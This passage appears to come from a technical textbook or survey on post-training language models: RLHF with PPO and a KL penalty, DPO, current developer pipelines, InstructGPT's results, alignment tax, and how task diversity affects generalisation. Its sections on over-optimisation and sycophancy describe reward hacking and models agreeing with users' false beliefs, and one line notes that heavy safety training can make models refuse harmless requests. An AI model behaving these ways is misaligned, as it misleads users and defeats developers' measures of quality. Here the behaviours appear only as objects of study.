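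The Bradley-Terry model makes some strong assumptions. It cannot represent circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and it treats labelers with different tastes as if they were one person. It also implies that people almost never err when one answer is far better. Christiano and colleagues doubted this and assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on choices from some of their labelers. The models predicted those labelers' choices 72.4% of the time and other labelers' choices 69.6% of the time. Labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

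### The training objective

In the third stage, the language model becomes the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for whatever chooses the actions. It writes an answer to a customer's prompt, and the reward model scores the answer. Ordinary backpropagation can't carry gradients from the score to the policy, because the answer consists of discrete tokens drawn at random, so Ouyang and colleagues used a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO makes the tokens of an answer more likely if the answer scored better than expected and less likely if it scored worse, and it limits how far the probabilities can move in one update. A second network, the value function, estimates the expected score.

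The score alone would be a poor target, so the full objective has two further terms. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the supervised model that the policy started from, and $z$ is a piece of pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02 and $\gamma$ to 27.8.

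The term with $\beta$ is the KL penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If each token in a 100-token answer is twice as likely under the policy as under the reference model, the logarithm is 100 × log 2, or about 69, and the penalty is 0.02 × 69, or about 1.4. This is a substantial penalty, because when two answers' rewards differ by 1.4, the reward model predicts an 80% preference for the higher-scoring one.

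The penalty mainly protects against errors in the reward model, which learned from a limited range of answers and can give high scores to strange text outside that range. Stiennon and colleagues demonstrated this by training policies with progressively weaker penalties. At first, people liked the summaries more as the reward rose. With further optimisation the summaries got worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Developers call it reward hacking when a policy earns high scores for answers that are not good.

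The KL penalty also preserves variety by rewarding the policy for keeping other answers possible. Without it, the best strategy is always to write the single highest-scoring answer. Ziegler and colleagues, whose labelers judged only the style of a continuation, also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The term with $\gamma$ is ordinary next-token prediction on pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues added it because reinforcement learning lowered the models' scores on some public language benchmarks, and also training on pretraining text largely prevented the drop. This term maintains the policy's general ability to predict text, while the KL penalty keeps the policy's answers to customers' prompts close to the supervised model's.

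### The ideal result

Without the pretraining term, the objective has an exact solution. For one prompt, the policy has to maximise the average reward minus the penalty:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The reward $r$ equals $\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$, so it can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

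The product under the fraction is nearly a probability distribution, except that it doesn't add up to 1. Dividing it by its sum over all answers, $Z(x)$, gives one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With this definition, the objective becomes $J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. This policy gives each answer the reference model's probability multiplied by the exponential of reward over $\beta$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

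Suppose the supervised model can give only three answers to the birthday request for a tiramisu recipe in under 100 words. The probabilities and rewards below are invented.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic recipe with Marsala, 90 words | 0.90 | −1 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Recipe without alcohol, 160 words | 0.09 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
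| Recipe without alcohol, 90 words | 0.01 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.41 |

At β = 1, the classic recipe's weight is 0.90 × e⁻¹ = 0.331. The long recipe without alcohol gets 0.09 × e¹ = 0.245 and the short one 0.01 × e² = 0.074. Dividing each weight by their sum, 0.650, gives the fourth column. The classic recipe has the lowest reward but remains the most likely answer because its starting probability was 0.90. Halving β doubles every exponent, and the classic recipe's probability falls to 9%.

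Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use the same solution to work out when a rare answer overtakes a common one. For answers $a$ and $b$,

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,a)-r(x,b)}{\beta}$$

The short recipe without alcohol starts out 90 times less likely than the classic one, a difference of log 90 = 4.5 in log probability. Its reward is 3 points higher, so it becomes more likely than the classic recipe once 3/β exceeds 4.5, that is, when β drops below 0.67. It becomes more likely than the long recipe when β drops below about 0.46. A small change in β or in the rewards can change the most likely answer, and Li and Liu suggest this as a reason why reward training can seem to alter behaviour suddenly.

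An answer with a reference probability of exactly zero stays at zero, however high its reward. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the limit comes from sampling. The reward model can only score answers that the policy generates. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning generated 256,000 answers in total, about eight per prompt. An answer with a one-in-a-billion chance would almost certainly never have appeared, so training could not have rewarded it directly. Researchers disagree about how far this limits reinforcement learning to what the pretrained model could already do.

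Real training may also stop well short of the ideal policy. Ziegler and colleagues tested this on a small model with a known reward. After 2 million continuations, as many as in their main experiments, the policy still received clearly less than the best possible reward for its distance from the reference model, though more training closed most of the gap. InstructGPT's training must have stopped much further from the ideal. With β at 0.02, the formula multiplies the odds between two answers by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, for every point of difference in their rewards, so the ideal policy would produce almost only the top-scoring answers. The length of training, as well as the penalty, therefore limits how far the policy moves from the reference model.

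### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same solution to do without both the separate reward model and reinforcement learning. Taking logarithms and rearranging the formula for $\pi^*$ expresses the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute for a real model. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a comparison, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards. $Z(x)$ therefore cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

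$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l)]\big),\qquad \ell(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\ell(y)$ is the log-ratio of the answer's probabilities under the policy and the reference model.

In the recipe example, the reward gap can be calculated from the changes in the policy's probabilities. At β = 1, the probability of the long recipe without alcohol rises from 0.09 to 0.38, a log-ratio of about 1.43, and that of the classic recipe falls from 0.90 to 0.51, a log-ratio of about −0.57. The difference between the log-ratios is 2, which equals the gap between the recipes' rewards of 1 and −1.

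Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0 and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a stronger push on pairs that the policy has in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the language model could degenerate. In their tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as or better than PPO.

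DPO is much simpler to run than PPO because it works on a fixed set of comparisons, like supervised training, and the policy doesn't have to generate anything. The fixed set is also its main weakness, because if the policy drifts towards a new kind of bad answer, the dataset may have no pair that corrects it, whereas PPO would sample and score such answers. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one drops faster.

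### What developers use now

A 2026 textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, still presents supervised training, reward modelling and policy optimisation as the standard RLHF pipeline, but notes that companies rarely run it just once and keep updating the comparisons, reward models and safety policies. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes a broader sequence of supervised training, then preference tuning, and finally reinforcement learning with automatic checks.

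Published models vary a good deal in how they apply this method. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the released stages of several open models, and three developers describe the stages of their own models in *Rufus-Air*, the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| Model | Stages after pretraining |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Supervised training, DPO, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards |
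| Apertus 1.5 8B | Supervised training, reinforcement learning, DPO, a final alignment stage |
| Mellum 2 | Supervised training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards |
| Rufus-Air | Supervised training, six stages of reinforcement learning on specific skills, RLHF |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Supervised training and reinforcement learning of specialist models, then distillation into one model |

All of them keep the supervised stage. The biggest change since InstructGPT is the verifiable reward, which comes from a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. OLMo 2 follows Lambert and colleagues' Tülu 3 recipe. It uses DPO for preferences and replaces the learned reward model with a fixed rule in the reinforcement-learning stage, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains. Its successor, Olmo 3, also has a DPO stage, with about 150,000 preference pairs according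 to *Alignment Pretraining*.

Developers avoid learned reward models in large part because of reward hacking. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model from January 2025, with rules that checked only accuracy and format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes its developers as writing that a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale reinforcement learning. Mellum 2's developers avoided reward models because a program could check the answer to every prompt in their reinforcement-learning data, and a learned judge would only have added noise.

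A program can't judge a birthday message or a short story, however, so developers still need preferences for open-ended work. Many now get them through AI feedback, in which a language model compares or grades answers according to a written rubric, and people may contribute little more than the rubric. This saves human labor, as it does when a model judges a benchmark, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the trained model may inherit the judge's biases.

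DeepSeek-V4's developers dropped the conventional reward model that outputs a single number. For tasks without an automatic check, the policy judges the answers, reasoning about each one against a rubric before scoring it. Reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. The developers report needing only a small, varied set of human annotations. This makes good use of a strong model's reasoning, but when grading, the model may miss the same mistakes it missed when writing.

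Amazon put RLHF last in training Rufus-Air, after the stages with more reliable rewards, so that the policy would have less time to exploit errors in the learned reward model. Training on instruction following came fairly early, even though a language model judged part of it, because the developers found little room for reward hacking there. For RLHF, they used an existing open reward model, and they chose reinforcement learning over DPO so that the reward would apply to the policy's own answers.

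This stage took some trial and error. Training on one set of prompts worsened scientific reasoning and instruction following, and the reward model could not reliably tell whether an answer met complicated constraints. The final run used 75,815 prompts from a public dialogue dataset, with a penalty on long answers. Claude Sonnet 4 compared the model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model, and the win rate rose from 83% to 89% on hard prompts and from 39% to 53% on creative writing. The optimiser was GRPO, which DeepSeek also uses. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the others' scores, so it doesn't need PPO's value function.

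In the last step of DeepSeek-V4's training, on-policy distillation replaces a reinforcement learning stage that earlier DeepSeek models had. The developers first train separate specialist models. The final model then writes answers and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on those answers. Unlike instruction tuning, this trains the model on its own answers, and unlike a reward, it gives feedback on every token.

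The Olmo 3 developers also released RL-Zero, a version trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with no supervised training beforehand. Researchers can therefore compare the model before and after reinforcement learning without having to separate out the effects of instruction tuning.

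## What human feedback changed in model behaviour, and what it cost

For InstructGPT in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues compared four versions of the same GPT-3 model: plain, with a good few-shot prompt, after supervised training, and after reinforcement learning. The comparison gives a rough idea of what each step added. They used test prompts from customers whose requests they had kept out of training, and their contractors judged the answers. Later research has mostly examined the drawbacks of training on human feedback.

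### What labelers preferred

Labelers liked each version better than the one before. In direct comparisons between models with 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT's answers to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time, to prompted GPT-3's 71% of the time, and to the supervised model's 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning clearly improved on both the prompted and supervised models, but the last two figures are within each other's margin of error, so it is unclear how much the demonstrations added beyond a good prompt.

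The test prompts put GPT-3 at a disadvantage because customers had written them for earlier InstructGPT models, but the results were similar on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. Labelers also found that InstructGPT attempted the wrong task less often and met explicit constraints more often. In tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

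Ouyang and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods from models. The table shows the results for the 175-billion-parameter models with a plain question-and-answer prompt.

| Version | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28% | 25% |
| Supervised training | 52% | 27% |
| Reinforcement learning, no pretraining text | 76% | 75% |
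| InstructGPT (with pretraining text) | 71% | 69% |

Supervised training nearly doubled the share of truthful answers, but almost all of the gain came from uninformative answers. After reinforcement learning, the truthful answers were usually informative too, though this depended on the prompt. When the prompt included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT was truthful 82% of the time but both truthful and informative only 49%.

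The results on toxic language suggest that the training mainly made the model more obedient. When prompted to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that prompt the advantage disappeared, and when prompted to be biased, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3. It was no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

### Preference and ability

People can prefer a model's answers even when it scores lower on benchmarks. Labelers preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, which had only 1.3 billion parameters, to the full-size GPT-3. Without examples in the prompt, the small model picked the right continuation on HellaSwag 55% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-3. In French-to-English translation, the small model scored 25.8 BLEU and GPT-3 scored 38.9. The small model was still more useful to customers because it did what they asked.

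OpenAI tested the effect on knowledge more directly in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, from the LSAT to a sommelier's theory test, before and after RLHF. The average score barely changed, from 73.7% before to 74.0% after. Every prompt contained worked examples with explanations, so the base model had little trouble recognising the task, and the scores mainly reflected knowledge and reasoning rather than the ability to understand instructions.

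Some individual exam scores changed more than the averages, in both directions. Scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15. The AP Microeconomics score dropped from 90.0% to 76.7%, but that exam has only 30 questions, so the difference is four answers. AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, or eight answers out of 60. Most of these changes could be due to chance.

OpenAI left out the free-response questions because the base model would have been at a disadvantage, so the comparison can't show whether RLHF improved essays or long solutions. It also covers only one model, from 2023, and developers' post-training now includes much more than RLHF.

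### Whose preferences the model learned

InstructGPT's labelers often disagreed, so there was no single set of preferences for the reward model to learn. The test reward models mentioned earlier, each trained on four of the five groups of labelers, predicted the fifth group's preferences almost as accurately as those of the other four. Labelers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as those who had.

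So the model had learned more than its own labelers' individual preferences. But the new labelers came from the same hiring companies, and most of the original ones were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI had chosen the original labelers partly because they agreed with its researchers, who also wrote the labeling instructions. The prompts came from customers on a waitlist that had started with OpenAI employees. Usually only one person judged each comparison, so many disagreements went unrecorded. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model to a specific group and don't claim it was the right one.

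The researchers' own preferences probably affected the answers too. They had told labelers to reward humility about what a model knows, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome.

### Lower scores on other tasks

Researchers call a loss of general ability from this kind of training an alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the pretrained model's score on a general test minus its score after safety training. The next table shows its effect on the 175-billion-parameter models. Each cell gives the score without examples in the prompt, then with examples.

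| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised | Reinforcement learning only | With pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension | 64.3 / 69.8 | 57.7 / 65.9 | 43.7 / 52.0 | 59.9 / 69.9 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic | 27.5 / 35.3 | 15.8 / 35.9 | 13.1 / 27.8 | 15.2 / 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 / 39.9 | 36.9 / 35.1 | 24.2 / 26.6 | 34.3 / 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation | 78.1 / 79.1 | 75.3 / 74.1 | 74.3 / 75.9 | 80.7 / 82.0 |

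Reinforcement learning alone lowered every score in the table, and training on pretraining text at the same time recovered much of the loss. On DROP, InstructGPT still scored only 15.2 without examples, against GPT-3's 27.5, but with examples it scored 33.3 and the gap shrank to two points. Much of the loss without examples probably came from how the model answered. For instance, it may have written fuller answers, which a score based on word overlap penalises.

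Ouyang and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty instead of adding pretraining text. On the smallest model, raising the penalty to 100 times its usual strength did not fully restore the scores on DROP and SQuADv2, and it lowered the reward considerably. Adding pretraining text worked better but doubled the training time.

The tax has not disappeared, though its size varies a lot. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes a method with an adjustable alignment strength. When the researchers raised the setting from 0 to 2, Qwen2.5-7B's score on grade-school mathematics fell from 82.2% to 65.5%, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell only from 57.0% to 54.7%. Both models' TruthfulQA scores rose. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), ordinary supervised training caused a severe tax on tasks outside the training data, and a more constrained version reduced it. Rufus-Air's loss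 of scientific reasoning with one set of RLHF prompts, mentioned earlier, is a 2026 example.

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that developers can avoid such losses by carefully adjusting the reward and the data mix. This fits the evidence from InstructGPT, where the choice of training data mattered more than the strength of the penalty. Developers now also train directly on mathematics and code, which can raise benchmark scores enough to hide losses from preference training. The survey also warns that too much safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

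### Too much optimisation

Stiennon and colleagues had found that people liked summaries less when training optimised too hard for the reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in detail by replacing people with a model. They treated the scores from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true, or "gold", scores and used that model to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons, then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

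The gold score rose at first and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the one it started from. After reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty). Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The constant $\alpha$ was about the same for every size of proxy, while larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their peak came later and was higher. Data mattered as well. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

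Simple noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable, the gold score would rise half as much as the proxy and would never drop. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise doesn't fit these assumptions or the policy exploits some other kind of error.

They also found that the KL penalty did not raise the gold score a policy could reach at a given distance from its starting point, and acted much like stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings, but it suggests the penalty limits the damage from a poor reward model without correcting its errors.

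The problem also affects methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), the decline can begin before DPO finishes its first pass through the data. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

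Developers therefore need to know how much optimisation their preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on the improvement in true reward:

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If $K$ is much less than $\log(pM)$, the policy misses some of the available improvement, and if $K$ is much greater, the policy risks over-optimising. Ten times as many comparisons justify increasing $K$ by only log 10, or about 2.3. Once data is the limit, doubling the improvement requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power,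 for example from a thousand to a trillion.

The derivation assumes that rewards are independent and normally distributed, which may not be true for real answers. Still, the predicted relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. Like Gao and colleagues' experiment, theirs leaves out disagreements between real people, which would presumably make over-optimisation harder to detect.

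### Less varied answers

RLHF also makes a model's answers more alike. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared supervised and RLHF-trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on summarisation and instruction following. They sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and measured variety by how many different word sequences the answers contained, how similar their meanings were, and how often they contradicted or implied each other.

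RLHF substantially reduced the variety of answers to the same prompt. On some measures, answers to different prompts also became more alike. But the RLHF models performed better on unfamiliar prompts, especially those very different from the training data. Kirk and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off between generalisation and variety.

Some loss of variety is desirable, because a base model may answer a request for tiramisu with a list of other requests. Supervised training had already removed much of this unwanted variety, but Kirk and colleagues measured a further drop after reinforcement learning from human feedback. That drop matters when someone wants ten different story ideas, or when a program samples many solutions and keeps the one that works.

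One likely reason is that a weak KL penalty, as described earlier, lets the policy concentrate its probability on a few high-scoring answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* also attributes severe cases, known as mode collapse, to weak regularisation and recommends a stronger penalty. The reward stage is not the only cause, though. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that supervised and reward-based training affect variety differently, depending on whether it is measured in next-token predictions or whole answers.

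Researchers were still concerned about lost variety in 2025. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* presents its constrained method partly as a way to stop the model's next-token probabilities from collapsing onto a few choices, and the 2025 survey of reinforcement learning treats the loss as a standard drawback of RLHF. This is weaker evidence than a repeat of Kirk and colleagues' measurements on current models, so it is hard to say whether the loss has grown or shrunk.

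### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's beliefs even when they are false. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used the formula for the ideal policy to work out when preference training makes sycophancy worse. Agreement becomes more common if answers that agree with the user have a higher average value of $e^{r/\beta}$ than answers that correct them, where $r$ is the learned reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty.

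A small bias in the reward changes a model's behaviour most where the model is already unsure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model endorses a user's mistake 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores half a point more than every correction. At β = 1, the ideal policy agrees 29% of the time, and at β = 0.25 it agrees 65% of the time. If the model started out agreeing only 0.1% of the time, it would still agree less than 1% of the time at β = 0.25.

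Shapira and colleagues tested how common such a bias is, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Picking the best-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its supervised version.

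The reward favoured the correction on most prompts, so preference training can make a model more truthful overall while making it more sycophantic in some cases. This sycophancy may come from labelers who find agreement more supportive or who share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues also cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI blamed a model's worse behaviour on giving too much weight to short-term preference signals.

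In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (September 2026), Chen, Ying and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models. They used science questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong once the user stated a wrong answer. In the run with the user's answer, they replaced the output of individual attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, with the output from the run without it. If the correct answer returned, that head had helped to carry the user's answer.

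In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small set of attention heads responded to the user's opinion several layers before the model retrieved an answer. The researchers had chosen questions on which the model always repeated the user's wrong answer, and replacing the output of four of these heads cut sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. The same heads responded when the user described the wrong answer without naming it. But a plain "Are you sure?" mostly involved different heads, some of which seemed to suppress the correct answer, so sycophancy may need more than one remedy.

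Chen, Ying and colleagues also tested the base version of the same model. Seven of its ten most influential opinion heads were also among the top ten in the instruction-tuned version, so post-training had strengthened a mechanism the base model already had. On a scale where 1 means fully restoring the original answer, the instruction-tuned model's ten strongest opinion heads had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. The heads that retrieve answers hardly changed.

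The doubling may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers chose the heads that were strongest after training. Across all the early heads, effects were about 1.33 times as large in the instruction-tuned model as in the base model. The comparison also covers all of Llama's post-training, so it can't separate the effect of human preferences from that of the supervised examples.

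## How much the variety of training tasks matters

Post-training is only useful if its effects carry over to requests that weren't in the training data. Many researchers think this depends on diversity, a word they use for at least four quantities: the number of tasks, the number of task types, the variety of wording, and how close the tasks are to what users ask. A thousand datasets of film reviews labelled positive or negative would count as a thousand tasks of one type. Ten ways of asking for the same translation vary the wording but add no task. A collection can have many tasks, types and phrasings but nothing close to a request a user might make, such as one for a birthday recipe. According to *From Macro to Micro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), most methods for controlling diversity consider only the instructions. The paper also measures the variety of tokens in the answers.

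### The number of tasks

By 2022, researchers had enough public data to vary the number of tasks on a large scale. Super-NaturalInstructions alone had 1,616 tasks. *OPT-IML*, from Meta (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022), merged eight existing collections into about 2,000 tasks. *The Flan Collection*, from Google (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023), studied a similar merged collection of over 1,800 tasks. The table lists what these studies and two earlier experiments on FLAN's data varied.

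| Source | Quantity varied | Range | What changed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Number of tasks | Up to 757 | Number of types |
| Longpre and colleagues | Number of tasks | 8 to over 1,800 | Number of types |
| Iyer and colleagues | Number of tasks | 16 to 1,024 | Number of types |
| Iyer and colleagues | Number of types | 4 to 93 | Number of tasks, from 673 upwards |
| Wei and colleagues | Number of types | 1 to 7 | Number of datasets |
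| Wei and colleagues | Datasets per type, and templates per dataset | 1 or 4 datasets; 1, 4 or 10 templates | Nothing; all seven types stayed |

The last column is a problem for most of these experiments because a random sample of 500 tasks nearly always covers more types than a sample of 50. A gain from "more tasks" may therefore be partly a gain from more types.

Wang and colleagues trained a T5 model with 3 billion parameters on random subsets of the 757 English training tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions. The model's score on held-out tasks rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tasks, up to the full 757. Adding examples of each task helped much less. The score stopped improving at 64 examples per task, or about 48,000 in total, although the collection averages over 3,000 per task. Wang and colleagues warn that training on more examples takes longer and risks overfitting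 to the training tasks.

Longpre and colleagues trained T5 models of five sizes on sets ranging from 8 tasks to the full collection. They tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects that was not part of the instruction tuning. Scores again rose with the logarithm of the number of tasks, and only the smallest model peaked before the full collection. But performance on the eight tasks included in every training set peaked at around 200 tasks in total, then declined. The larger models peaked later and declined less.

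*Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (Chung, Hou and colleagues, 2022), which introduced this collection, found that gains slowed after a few hundred tasks. This is partly because a logarithmic gain flattens when plotted against the number of tasks. The number of tasks doubles five times between 8 and 256, but fewer than three times between 256 and 1,836.

Iyer and colleagues used a larger model, OPT with 30 billion parameters, and trained every version for 4,000 steps, so the versions with more tasks did not get more training. Each smaller set of tasks was contained in the next larger one. Adding tasks improved performance on held-out types of task and on new tasks of familiar types. Performance on tasks already in the training data stayed the same, even when more tasks of the same type were added. Like Longpre and colleagues, they found that additional tasks mainly help with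 tasks the model was not trained on.

### What a logarithmic gain costs

If $T$ is the number of training tasks, a logarithmic gain means that the held-out score follows

$$S(T)=a+b\log_2T$$

where $b$ is the number of points gained from each doubling. One more task adds about $b/(T\ln 2)$ points, so the thousandth task is worth a tenth as much as the hundredth. Going from 128 tasks to 256 and going from 757 to 1,514 should bring the same improvement, but the first step requires 128 new tasks and the second requires 757. If every task costs the same to write, each further gain of $b$ points costs twice as much as the last.

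Creating the tasks for Super-NaturalInstructions mostly took people's time. Its 88 contributors wrote the tasks, and each submission typically went through four to six rounds of review over several days. Having a model generate tasks, as in Self-Instruct, reduces the work per task but doesn't obviously change the shape of the curve.

Wang and colleagues also compared adding training tasks with using a bigger model. T5-large, with 770 million parameters, scored 48.0 after training on 757 tasks, while T5-3B scored 48.4 after training on 128. Training on 5.9 times as many tasks almost made up for having about a quarter of the parameters.

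They found that the score also rises with the logarithm of the number of parameters, $N$, which allows a rough exchange rate. Suppose the two effects simply add up:

$$S=a+b\log T+c\log N$$

If we treat the scores of 48.0 and 48.4 as equal, then $b\log 5.9\approx c\log 3.9$, so $b/c$ is about 0.77. Doubling the number of tasks then helps about as much as multiplying the parameters by $2^{0.77}$, or 1.7. At this rate, T5-large would need about 24,000 tasks to match an 11-billion-parameter T5 trained on 757.

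The rate comes from one pair of models on one benchmark, which is too little evidence to extrapolate it to 24,000 tasks. Still, it suggests that adding tasks can replace a modest increase in model size but soon becomes an expensive way to replace a large one. Whether the expense is worthwhile also depends on how much people will use the model, because writing tasks is a one-time cost, whereas a bigger model costs more every time it runs.

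### Types of task and wording

Wei and colleagues tested whether training on more types of task improves performance on types the model hasn't been trained on. They held out natural language inference, commonsense reasoning and question answering without reference documents, then trained FLAN on between one and seven other types, starting with those that had the most datasets. The average score on the held-out types rose with each added type except sentiment analysis, and it was still rising at seven. They added the types in a fixed order, so the experiment can't show which types helped most.

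Each new type also added new datasets, so Wei and colleagues ran a second experiment with all seven types in every run. Using four datasets per type instead of one improved the average by almost 10%. A model can therefore benefit from more datasets for a task it is already trained on, perhaps because it is less likely to learn the quirks of a single dataset.

Varying the wording of the instructions mattered much less. With one dataset per task type, training on ten instruction templates per dataset instead of one made little difference, and with four datasets per type it made none. This surprised Wei and colleagues, who had expected the extra templates to stop the model from overfitting to particular phrasings.

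Larger changes to the prompt do matter. Longpre and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter T5 on a mixture of prompts with and without worked examples. When they removed the prompts with examples from training, the model's MMLU score fell from 52.4 to 38.7 on test prompts with examples, as expected, but also from 50.3 to 47.3 on test prompts without them. Removing examples changes the information in a prompt, while Wei and colleagues' templates changed its phrasing.

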